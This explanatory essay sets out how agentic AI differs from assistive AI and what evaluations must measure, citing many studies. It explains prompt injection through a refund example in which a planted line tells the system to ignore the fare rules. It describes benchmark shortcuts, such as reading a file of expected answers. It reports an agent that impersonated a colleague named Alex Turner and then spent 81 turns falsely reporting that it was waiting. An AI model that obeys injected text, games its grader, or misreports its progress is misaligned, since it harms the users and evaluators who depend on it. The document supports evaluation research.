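# How agentic AI systems differ from assistive ones, and what evaluations must measure

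## What separates an agentic AI system from an assistive one?

An assistive AI system is one whose output takes effect only after a person has judged it and acted on it. A program that drafts emails or suggests lines of code is assistive as long as somebody reads its output and decides what to do with it. An agentic AI system, or agent, chooses a sequence of steps towards a goal and carries them out itself, changing things outside the system such as files, bookings and bank balances. Most current systems of both kinds run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. "Assistive" here does not refer to assistive technology for disabled people.

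In most cases, an AI system is agentic if its output takes effect before a person has judged it, and assistive otherwise. The distinction matters to evaluators because the quality of an assistive system's results depends on both the system and the person reviewing its output, who can catch mistakes before they take effect. An agentic system's mistakes reach the records before anyone checks them.

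The field has no standard definition of "agent." *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces conflicting uses of the term in computer science back to the 1970s and finds that leading AI companies still define it differently. OpenAI defines an agent as a system that independently accomplishes tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's definition requires that the language model direct its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent worry that researchers test systems with very different abilities under one name and then cannot compare the results.

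### The loop of observation, action and new state

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports a more precise definition, used at a global bank. The bank defines an agentic system as one that forms and executes its own sequence of actions, which invoke other systems and change their state. "State" means the condition of the files, databases, accounts and services that a system can read or change. According to Ali and colleagues, changing state separates an agent from a conversational assistant and also raises the risk, because errors spread into records and into the decisions people later base on them.

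The test of whether a system's actions take effect before a person judges them only partly overlaps with the bank's definition. A system that changes a booking without review is not assistive, regardless of who planned the steps. To count as an agent, it must also have chosen those steps itself.

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, for example a passenger's message or the result of a database query, and picks an action. Often the action is a call to a tool, which is a function in other software that the model can invoke. The call may change the state of that software, and the next observation then comes from a world that the agent has already altered. Ali and colleagues put this into the standard notation of sequential decision-making. At step $t$ the agent has an observation $o_t$ and a memory $m_t$. Its policy $\pi$, which runs on an underlying model $\theta$, turns these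 into an action $a_t$:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, m_t)$$

A rule $\mu$ then updates the memory with what the agent has just seen and done:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu(m_t, o_t, a_t)$$

If the action was a tool call, it can also move the state of the outside software from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$:

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $T$ gives the probability of each possible new state, and $\sim$ means "drawn from". The same action in the same state can have different results. For example, a payment service may work on one call and time out on the next. The agent receives only observations from the state and never sees all of it.

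An assistive system also fits the formula for $a_t$, with text as the action. It differs from an agentic system in how the state transitions to a new one. The text appears on a clerk's screen, but no money moves and no bookings change until the clerk acts.

### One refund, handled twice

A passenger writes to an airline to cancel a flight and asks for the fare back. The airline refunds some tickets and not others.

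Suppose a clerk handles the request with an AI drafting assistant. The clerk opens the booking, pastes the passenger's message and the fare conditions into the assistant, and asks for a reply. The assistant produces a polite letter promising a full refund. The clerk notices that the fare is non-refundable, rewrites the letter and sends it. The assistant made a serious error, but it changed nothing in the booking system.

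Now suppose the airline gives the same request to an agent. The agent reads the message, looks up the booking, fetches the fare conditions, cancels the seat, refunds the passenger's card and writes to confirm. If it misreads the fare conditions in the same way, it will have cancelled the seat and sent the refund before anyone at the airline knows.

Agentic and assistive AI systems differ along six dimensions. Five are adapted from *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which places AI systems on seven design scales that run from a simple chatbot to the most flexible agent. The sixth, the human role, comes from research on autonomy.

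*Task control* refers to who decides the steps. The clerk decides to open the booking first and ask for a draft second, and the assistant answers one request at a time. The agent chooses the order itself, without a developer setting it, so it may check the fare conditions before the booking or stop to ask the passenger for a reference number. Kim and colleagues describe a middle stage, in which a developer fixes the sequence in advance.

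On *state*, their scale runs from systems that only respond, to systems that also retrieve information, to systems that modify their environment. The drafting assistant doesn't change the bookings, while the agent cancels a seat and makes a payment. The agent may also cause a side effect, a change that the task did not call for, such as cancelling the return flight.

*Tool use* follows from this. The assistant needs at most a search over the fare rules, while the agent needs one tool to cancel and another to pay. It has to pick the right tool, enter the right amount and handle calls that fail halfway. Ali and colleagues want evaluators to tag every tool beforehand by its permissions and by whether its effects can be undone, since a search and a payment are very different actions.

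The assistant can start every case with no *memory* of earlier ones, because the clerk remembers them. An agent may have persistent memory, which is information it stores in one session and uses in later ones. A note that this passenger received an exception last month could help the agent with the next request, or could lead it to treat that exception as a rule.

The *human role* is smaller in an agentic system. Rather than judge every draft, a supervisor may need to approve only refunds above a certain sum, or may only read a log at the end of the day.

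The *attack surface* is the set of points at which an outsider can influence what a system does. A passenger can add a line to the message telling the system to ignore the fare rules and approve the refund. This is prompt injection, where someone plants text in material that a system reads and the system treats it as an instruction. The drafting assistant may follow the planted line too, but the direct result is a bad letter shown to a clerk, whereas the agent can end up making a payment. The agent also has more places to attack, because its tools, its memory and anything else it reads while working are all possible ways in.

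| Dimension | Assistive system | Agentic system | What an evaluation of the agent has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task control | A person sets the steps; the system answers one request at a time | The system chooses the steps and their order | Whether it reaches the goal reliably over repeated runs |
| State | Stays as it is until a person acts | The system changes it during the run | The records afterwards, side effects included |
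| Tool use | None, or look-up only | Tools that write, cancel or pay | Choice of tool, correctness of each call, recovery from failure |
| Memory | None, or one session | Often persistent | Behaviour over several sessions, including with outdated notes |
| Human role | Judges each output before it takes effect | Approves some actions, or watches | Whether people notice errors in time to stop them |
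| Attack surface | The request and any text a person supplies | Everything the system reads, plus its tools and memory | What an attacker can make the system do |

### Autonomy is separate from capability, initiative and number of models

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that how agentic a system is differs from how capable it is. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a decision that developers make. A very capable system that must consult its user before each action therefore has less autonomy than a much weaker one that does a simple job on its own.

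*Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) draws the line differently, counting planning and reflection as part of what makes a system agentic. It classes a model that reasons for minutes or hours before it answers as agentic, and describes earlier generative AI as having "assistive autonomy". By the test of effect before judgement, a model that reasons for an hour over a refund letter is still assistive if the clerk reads the letter before it goes out. This test seems better for evaluation, because longer reasoning may improve the letter but does not change the airline's accounts.

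In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Weiss (2026) distinguishes a system's autonomy, or how independently it operates, from its initiative, or whether it starts without a person's command. Text-editor checkers that comment unasked on a writer's latest claims have low autonomy and high initiative, which Weiss calls "Assistance". Weiss calls the reverse "Delegation", as when a chain of agents starts only on command and then extracts data from research papers without human involvement. A drafting assistant that prepares a reply as soon as a passenger's message arrives is therefore still assistive, and a refund agent that waits for a clerk to press a button is still an agent. Weiss's "Assistance" is narrower than "assistive", which also covers ordinary chatbots that respond only when prompted.

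The literature disagrees on whether agentic AI requires more than one model. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, reserve "AI agents" for single systems that use tools on a bounded task, and "agentic AI" for groups of specialised agents that divide a goal among themselves and coordinate. By these definitions, the refund system is an AI agent but not agentic AI. Schneider uses "agentic AI" for the field that studies agents, whether there is one agent or many. Lassiter and Bent list the mixing of the two terms among the field's problems. Sapkota and colleagues' distinction is useful because coordination causes failures of its own, but it is separate from the distinction between agentic and assistive systems. One model with access to the payment system is an agent, even though a group of five that criticise each other's drafts for a clerk is assistive.

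### Cases that strain the definition

In a third version of the refund, a model reads the passenger's message and the fare conditions and outputs "yes" or "no". If the output is "yes", the payment system issues the refund. Nobody reviews the answer, but the model doesn't choose any of the steps, because a developer set them all in advance.

Arrangements like this are common. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) studied 6,003 public workflows that contained a language model. The workflows came from n8n, a platform where users automate processes by linking boxes that represent applications and services. The researchers followed the connections up to six steps downstream from each model to see whether its output could reach an external action, such as sending an email or writing to a database, and what lay in between.

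In 1,592 workflows (26.5%), the output could reach an action unchecked. In 2,509 (41.8%), it passed through workflow logic, such as a condition or a format check, but no person reviewed it. Only 167 (2.8%) required a person's approval. Tang and colleagues found no path to an external action in another 1,363 (22.7%) and could not classify the remaining 372 (6.2%).

A logic gate is not human judgement. Somebody may have written a rule that approves refunds under 100 euros, but nobody looks at each refund. If logic gates don't count as human review, output can take effect without human review in 4,101 workflows (68.3%).

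Tang and colleagues labelled a workflow human-gated if even one of its paths ran through a person, so some of the 167 may also contain paths that nobody checks. They accepted only explicit signs of approval, so they may also have missed informal checks. They counted any step that may interact with an outside service as an external action. That could include saving a reply as a draft in Gmail, although they point out that a person still decides whether to send a saved draft. Public templates tend to be tutorials and demonstrations, and the files show how a workflow is designed, not what happens when it runs. The study is good evidence that designs without review are common on this platform, but it cannot show what share of AI systems in use act without review.

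Not all of those 4,101 workflows are agents, either. Ali and colleagues use "agentic workflow" for a process whose developer fixes the flow of control and lets the model fill in certain steps, and "agentic system" for one in which the model directs the flow. Most of the enterprise deployments they observed were agentic workflows. The yes-or-no refund pipeline is best called plain automation. It isn't assistive, because no one judges its output, and it isn't an agent, because it doesn't choose its own steps. An evaluator should inspect the resulting bookings and payments as closely as an agent's, but can spend much less effort on the steps that produced them.

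The opposite case is a research tool that plans its own searches, reads for an hour and writes a report. Many people would call it an agent, but if it only reads, it is assistive by the test, because it changes nothing that other people rely on and its report has no effect until somebody reads it. It still chooses its own steps, so its task control is that of an agent, and an evaluation has to cover that part of its behaviour. Cases like this make six dimensions more useful than a single label.

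A system that asks for human approval is still an agent if people approve its actions without judging them. Suppose a programmer's coding tool asks for permission before every command. The programmer is supposed to judge each command before it takes effect, but after the fortieth request presses "yes" without reading. From then on, commands take effect unjudged, so the tool in this use is an agent, regardless of how its documentation describes it. To classify the tool, an evaluator needs evidence of how users respond to these requests, such as how long they take to approve them. Evaluators also need to measure how often deployed agents stop for a person at all, rather than assume it.

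### Scales of autonomy, and why the label belongs to a deployment

Engineers graded the division of work between people and machines long before language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment, which Parasuraman and colleagues later refined into a model of types and levels. According to *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), Parasuraman and colleagues extended the scale across four functional types of human-machine interaction. An evaluator can therefore rate one machine at different levels for different functions instead of giving it a single number.

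Feng and colleagues offer a recent scale for AI agents, with five levels that take their names from what is left for the user to do:

- As an *operator*, the user plans and directs the work, and the system helps on request or makes suggestions that wait for approval.
- As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
- As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
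- As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only in specified risky situations that need a green light.
- As an *observer*, the user can do no more than monitor.

Assistive systems sit at the operator level. From the collaborator level upwards the system carries out at least some of the work by itself.

Feng and colleagues show that autonomy is a matter of design by describing one agent at different levels of autonomy. The model, its tools, the computer it runs on and the user's request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States all stay the same. When the user is an operator, the system suggests search terms and completes lines of code while the user does the research. When the user is a consultant, the system draws up the plan and does the reading, and the user comments. These are illustrations, not experiments, but they are enough to show that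 an agent's autonomy can change without any change to the model.

The airline could do the same by connecting the model behind the drafting assistant to the booking and payment tools and removing the clerk from the process. The assistive system would then become an agent without any change to the model. "Agentic" therefore describes a deployment, meaning a model together with its tools, its permissions and the people around it. The term can also apply to only part of a deployment. If the airline requires approval only for refunds above 200 euros, and the supervisor really reads those requests, the system is assistive for large refunds and agentic for small refunds and all seat cancellations.

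A model's score at drafting letters is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will perform with access to payments. Ali and colleagues raise a related complaint about public tests of agents, which score a model inside one fixed software set-up. A bank instead buys a product whose memory, controls and tool connections it does not design, and Ali and colleagues argue that these components do more than the model to determine the outcome.

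### Basic vocabulary of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of grading them, and a score is the resulting number, usually the share of tasks a system passes. Older benchmarks mostly compare an answer with a known label. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agentic benchmark as one that gives an agent a task, an environment and a set of tools, lets it act over several rounds, and compares the outcome with a correct one. The agent harness is the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and manages its input. The trajectory is the full record of one run, with its messages, tool calls, results and actions in order.

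Three kinds of validity determine whether a score means what it seems to mean. Task validity holds when a system can pass a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. Zhu and colleagues found a failure similar to the refund example in the airline customer-service tasks of the τ-bench benchmark. Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is meant to recognise this and decline. An "agent" that returned nothing passed these impossible tasks and so scored 38%, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

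An evaluation has outcome validity when its grader reports success if and only if the system did the task. A grader that checks the agent's last message for the words "your refund is on its way" lacks outcome validity, because the agent can write those words without making the payment.

Protocol validity concerns everything that turns a task into a score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the protocol into the environment, the flow of information to the agent, the scoring rule and the checks that the agent earned its credit in the intended way. A score supports a claim about an ability only if the agent needs that ability to succeed under the protocol. If the refund agent can open a file in the test environment that lists the expected refunds, it can get full marks without understanding fare rules, even though the tasks are sensible and the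 grader is accurate. Protocol validity overlaps with task validity, since Zhu and colleagues also require benchmark builders to keep the answers out of an agent's reach. There are more such shortcuts when an agent has more tools, because every file it can open and every setting it can change is another possible route to the answer.

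## What has to be measured when a person does the work with an assistant?

When a clerk uses an assistant to draft letters to passengers, the result is the letter the clerk sends, not the draft on the screen. The clerk decides what to paste into the assistant, whether to believe the draft and how much of it to use. A benchmark that gives a model complete questions and grades its answers leaves out all these decisions, so even an accurate score can be a poor predictor of the quality of the letters passengers receive.

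Suppose an airline's clerks answer 200 refund requests with an assistant that drafts 180 of the replies correctly (90%). The clerks spoil 10 of the good drafts and fix 6 of the 20 bad ones, so they send 176 correct replies (88%). The airline then buys a better model, which gets 184 drafts right (92%), but its 16 mistakes look more plausible and the clerks catch none of them. If they again spoil 10 good drafts, they send only 174 correct replies (87%), fewer than before even though the new model's drafts are more accurate.

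The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that making an AI system as accurate as possible on its own can make the person and system less useful as a team, because people struggle to predict how a very complex model will behave.

A medical trial led by the University of Oxford found a much larger gap. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, and the rest used any other source they liked. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less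 than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the group without them. Participants often left out details that the models needed, and they did not always take up a correct suggestion. The models are now old, but a stronger model's results would still depend on what users tell it and whether they believe its answers.

### Uplift and the randomised comparison

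Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. The standard way to measure it is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people or tasks to a treatment group, which has the system, or a control group, which doesn't. If clerks answering letters chose when to use an assistant, the fastest clerks might use it most, or everyone might save it for easy letters. The comparison would then mix those differences with the assistant's effect.

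If clerks get 160 of 200 letters right (80%) without the first assistant and 176 right (88%) with it, the uplift is 8 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.1. The calculation doesn't use the model's own score of 90%.

Uplift can also be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word suggests an improvement that the evidence may not support. Safety researchers often use the word to mean a gain in what people can do, especially one that creates a risk, while researchers on human performance use it to mean any measurable gain in output.

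### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Safety researchers want to know whether language models could help untrained people do dangerous biological work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The control group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the researchers chose for their scores on biology benchmarks.

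The preregistered main endpoint was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the group with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the group without them (6.6%).

This result is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

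Other measures favoured the group with models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added a pooled analysis, which estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, but with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, though the trial did not establish one.

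Participants' activity records help explain why high benchmark scores led to so little benefit. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners lack the knowledge to notice such errors. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

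*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should abandon formal hypothesis tests and instead describe in detail how people work with the system. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports part of this, since its step-by-step records showed progress that the count of completions did not. But those records show a difference between the groups only because the trial had a control group, so detailed description should supplement a randomised design rather than replace it.

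Keeping a control group free of AI is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, warns that search engines now include AI in their results, that participants can use commercial tools after hours, and that people who know each other may pass on what they learn. Each of these would make the two groups more alike and could hide a real effect. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network. Four people in the control group still reported occasionally getting help from AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

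### Software developers, with and without AI

The best-known trial of AI assistance comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, averaging two hours each. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. Randomising tasks rather than people let them compare each developer's work with and without AI, which helps when there are only 16 developers.

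The researchers measured the effect as a change in the expected time $E$ that a task takes:

$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

A negative $S$ means AI saves time. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. $S$ was actually +19%, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. Economics experts had predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

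The slowdown result is now dated. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, on large projects they already knew very well. Becker and colleagues said at the time that later models might speed up the same people. The gap of about 40 percentage points between how the developers thought AI had affected their speed and the measured effect is the more lasting result, because it is a reason to distrust any estimate of uplift based on asking users.

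METR had difficulty repeating the trial with newer tools. The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, so METR thinks its estimates are likely too low. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

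METR also found its time measurements unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy. If a developer sets three agents to work on three tasks, has all three results an hour later and logs an hour for each task, the logged total is three hours, although only one has passed. Logging only the minutes the developer spent on each task gives a fair measure of effort, but does not show how long the task took to finish.

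Another METR study (2026) handled overlapping work differently. It analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven METR technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the person typed at least one message in it. Each window counted once, however many agents were running. An LLM judge (a language model used to grade another system's work) then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Dividing that estimate by the working time gave a time-savings factor of between 1.5 and 13.

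The person with the highest figure also ran the most agents in parallel, at least 2.3 on average, not counting the helpers those agents launched. This is only a correlation among seven people, but it suggests that trials in which people get one task at a time could understate how much AI helps those who work on several at once. METR recommends that future trials allow parallel work or use larger tasks.

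The savings are upper limits, because nobody did the same work without AI and people turn to Claude Code where they expect it to help. If a researcher works four times as fast during four hours of coding and no faster during four hours of meetings, the gain over the whole day is 2.5 times. People also use agents for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the same caution about its own estimates of engineering time, since engineers without AI would build less or build something different.

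### What the person adds to a coding agent

A trial with two groups shows what the system adds to the person. To see what the person adds to the system, researchers must also run the system alone. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured both on programming tasks. Each of the 45 participants attempted two tasks without AI and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding agent. The agent could edit files by itself, but the participant decided what to submit.

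Participants passed the tasks in 17 of 90 attempts (18.89%) on their own and in 28 of 90 (31.11%) with the agent. Copilot, running on Claude Sonnet 4 without a person, passed 0.67% of a fixed set of 450 tasks, and 2.89% when a researcher stepped in to fix purely procedural failures.

The person adds about 30 percentage points and the agent adds 12, but Luo and colleagues selected the tasks to produce gaps like these. They accepted a task template only if a baseline agent solved at most 5% of its test instances and every other leading model they tried solved at most 10%, so the near-zero score of AI alone is mostly a result of the selection. They also added repetitive work and unfamiliar algorithms to make the tasks inefficient to do by hand, and gave people an hour for each. The study shows that people and agents do better together on some tasks, but it cannot show how common such tasks are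 in ordinary programming.

The participants were students and recent graduates who already used coding agents, and the models date from July 2025. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that newer agents may solve some of the tasks alone, so a person's contribution has to be remeasured for each generation of models. The agents also contributed ideas as well as code, as 51% of participants said they had switched to a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed.

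*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 322 jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. The jobs did not have to be ones that AI fails at, and they are closer to real demand, although all of them are simple, well defined and fixed-price. Expert freelancers write 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job and grade what an agent delivers, whether it works alone or with human help.

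### The choice of outcome can change the answer

An assistant may speed up one step of a job without speeding up the whole job as much. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting platform GitHub as they adopted successive AI tools. With all the tools combined, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases (finished versions that users can install) by 30%.

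The 180% includes the work of agents that complete whole tasks unsupervised. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, is the most clearly assistive tool in the study. Its effect also shrinks from lines of code to commits to releases, which increased by 228%, 36% and 10% respectively. An evaluator could report any of these figures as the tool's effect on productivity.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, combine it with other changes and prepare the release. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. A standard production function shows how strong this limit is. Let $X$ be the amount of code, $H$ the human effort at the next stage and $Y$ the finished output, with equal weights chosen for illustration:

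$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of $-3$ corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1, so does $Y$. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by no more than 26%.

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, rather than assigning tools at random. They found no difference in trends between the two groups before adoption, and ran placebo tests on coding tools without AI. These checks make the estimates more credible, but the estimates could still be too high if developers adopted a tool just as they started an ambitious project. Such timing would not easily explain why the effect is smaller for releases than for commits. In four app marketplaces,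 the researchers also found more new apps but no increase in total use, which could mean that the extra apps are poor or that users have yet to find them.

An assistant can also speed up work more than it increases the work's value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but that the project barely needed. These are self-reports, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the difference between the speed and value estimates is more informative than either estimate alone.

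For the airline, counting drafts per hour would make the assistant look best, but counting correct letters per hour would be a better measure. If a supervisor has to sign off each refund and already has a backlog, counting correctly settled refunds would be better still.

### The case for testing people and AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in the position paper *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*, argue that the field should make much more use of "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task jointly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page about the project, describes a score as a function of two budgets:

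$$Y = f_i(K, L)$$

Here $K$ is the computing budget for model $i$, $L$ is human time in minutes, and $Y$ is performance on the task. Setting $K$ to zero gives the performance of the person alone, and setting $L$ to zero gives that of the model alone. The derivative $\partial f_i / \partial L$ is how much one more minute of human time adds to performance. An airline could use it to decide whether clerks should spend two minutes on each draft or five.

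One argument for testing systems with people is that developers improve what benchmarks measure, so benchmarks without people favour systems that replace people. Kulveit and colleagues add that such benchmarks give developers little reason to build systems that ask clarifying questions, admit uncertainty or help a user learn. This is a plausible prediction about how developers respond to benchmarks, but the trials described above don't test it. A stronger argument, which doesn't depend on that prediction, is that if people will use a system's output, a test without people doesn't measure how well the system works when they do.

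The most obvious objection is cost. Researchers have to recruit, train and pay participants, obtain ethical approval and wait for results, whereas they can cheaply rerun an automated benchmark on every new model. METR expects trials to become more expensive as working without AI takes longer by comparison. Kulveit and colleagues reply that research groups could share platforms and use simulated users for early tests. They concede that today's simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users, so they cannot replace real participants. The medical trial supports that caution, because simulated patients did not predict the failures Bean and colleagues saw with real people.

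People also vary in skill and motivation, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. Larger samples help, as do designs in which each participant works under both conditions, but they make the study more expensive.

Slow trials are a bigger problem for AI than for most subjects of research, because the models change so quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Two of the companies released new models while it was running, and the researchers warn against using their result to estimate the worst that current models could do. A trial of this kind estimates one effect at one point in time. Its findings about how people use a model, such as which errors they miss, may stay useful longer than its percentages.

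Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of models alone for quick screening, use simulated users while developers work on the design, and bring in real participants when a system is close to deployment. They also accept that a self-driving car needs thorough testing by itself, even though it shares the road with people. The same applies to the refund agent if no clerk will read its decisions before the money moves. A trial with clerks would make the agent look better than it is, because they would correct mistakes that nobody will correct in actual use. Evaluators have to test the agent alone and treat any supervisor who can stop it as a separate part of the system with its own error rate.

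## How is reliability measured when the system chooses its own steps?

A clerk who works with a drafting assistant decides each step, so a mistake in one draft need not affect later steps. A refund agent bases each step on the results of earlier ones. If it opens the wrong passenger's booking, it then cancels the wrong seat and refunds the wrong card, even if it carries out those steps perfectly.

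Evaluators have to run an agent on whole tasks, more than once each, to measure its reliability. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, treat variation between runs as a result in its own right, because an agent that fails occasionally may be unacceptable even if its average score is high.

### How errors accumulate over a run

The simplest model assumes that a task has $N$ necessary steps and that the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of getting every step right is $p^N$. With 50 steps at 98% each, that is

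$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

Agents can also notice mistakes and correct them. If an agent detects and repairs a share $d$ of its errors before they do any damage, only $(1-p)(1-d)$ of its steps leave an error behind. With $d$ at 80%, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of success becomes

$$\bigl(1 - 0.02 \times 0.2\bigr)^{50} = 0.996^{50} \approx 0.82$$

Both figures assume independence, which is usually false, partly because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent never makes a mistake on the simpler half of the refund requests and gets each step right 96% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 98%, but it completes about 56% of the 50-step runs without an error, not 36%. Putting an average step accuracy into the formula can therefore make an agent look less reliable than it is.

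Errors also make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, then planted wrong outputs in the record of earlier steps. The models became less accurate on later steps, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They also read failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they warn that judging whether a step in these tasks was correct is subjective.

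*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an older system built on GPT-4 in which code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Failed edits are more common on hard tasks, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment with planted errors avoids this problem because the researchers chose where to put the errors.

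If errors come in clusters, the 82% estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the agent is as good at repairs after a mistake as before one. Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how much depends on recovery. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed for good. At each step, a clean run has a chance $q$ of picking up an error. A contaminated run has a chance $r$ of recovering and a chance $b$ of failing. If $u_t$ is the probability that a run is clean after $t$ steps, and $v_t$ the probability that it is contaminated, then

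$$u_{t+1} = (1-q)\,u_t + r\,v_t \qquad\qquad v_{t+1} = q\,u_t + (1-r-b)\,v_t$$

The chance that the run has survived so far is $u_t + v_t$. With $q = 3\%$ and $b = 5\%$, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never recovers. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. Wang and colleagues chose these three rates for illustration and did not measure them.

Their own data on recovery come from 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. The original error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. These figures cannot give a general repair rate, because the sample excluded runs in which an agent fixed its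 mistake and succeeded. Another limitation is that a single instance of a language model annotated each run. The study is better evidence that failing agents often have the information they need and don't use it.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Its mistakes were in a few early steps, and a count of correct steps would not show how little those 81 turns achieved.

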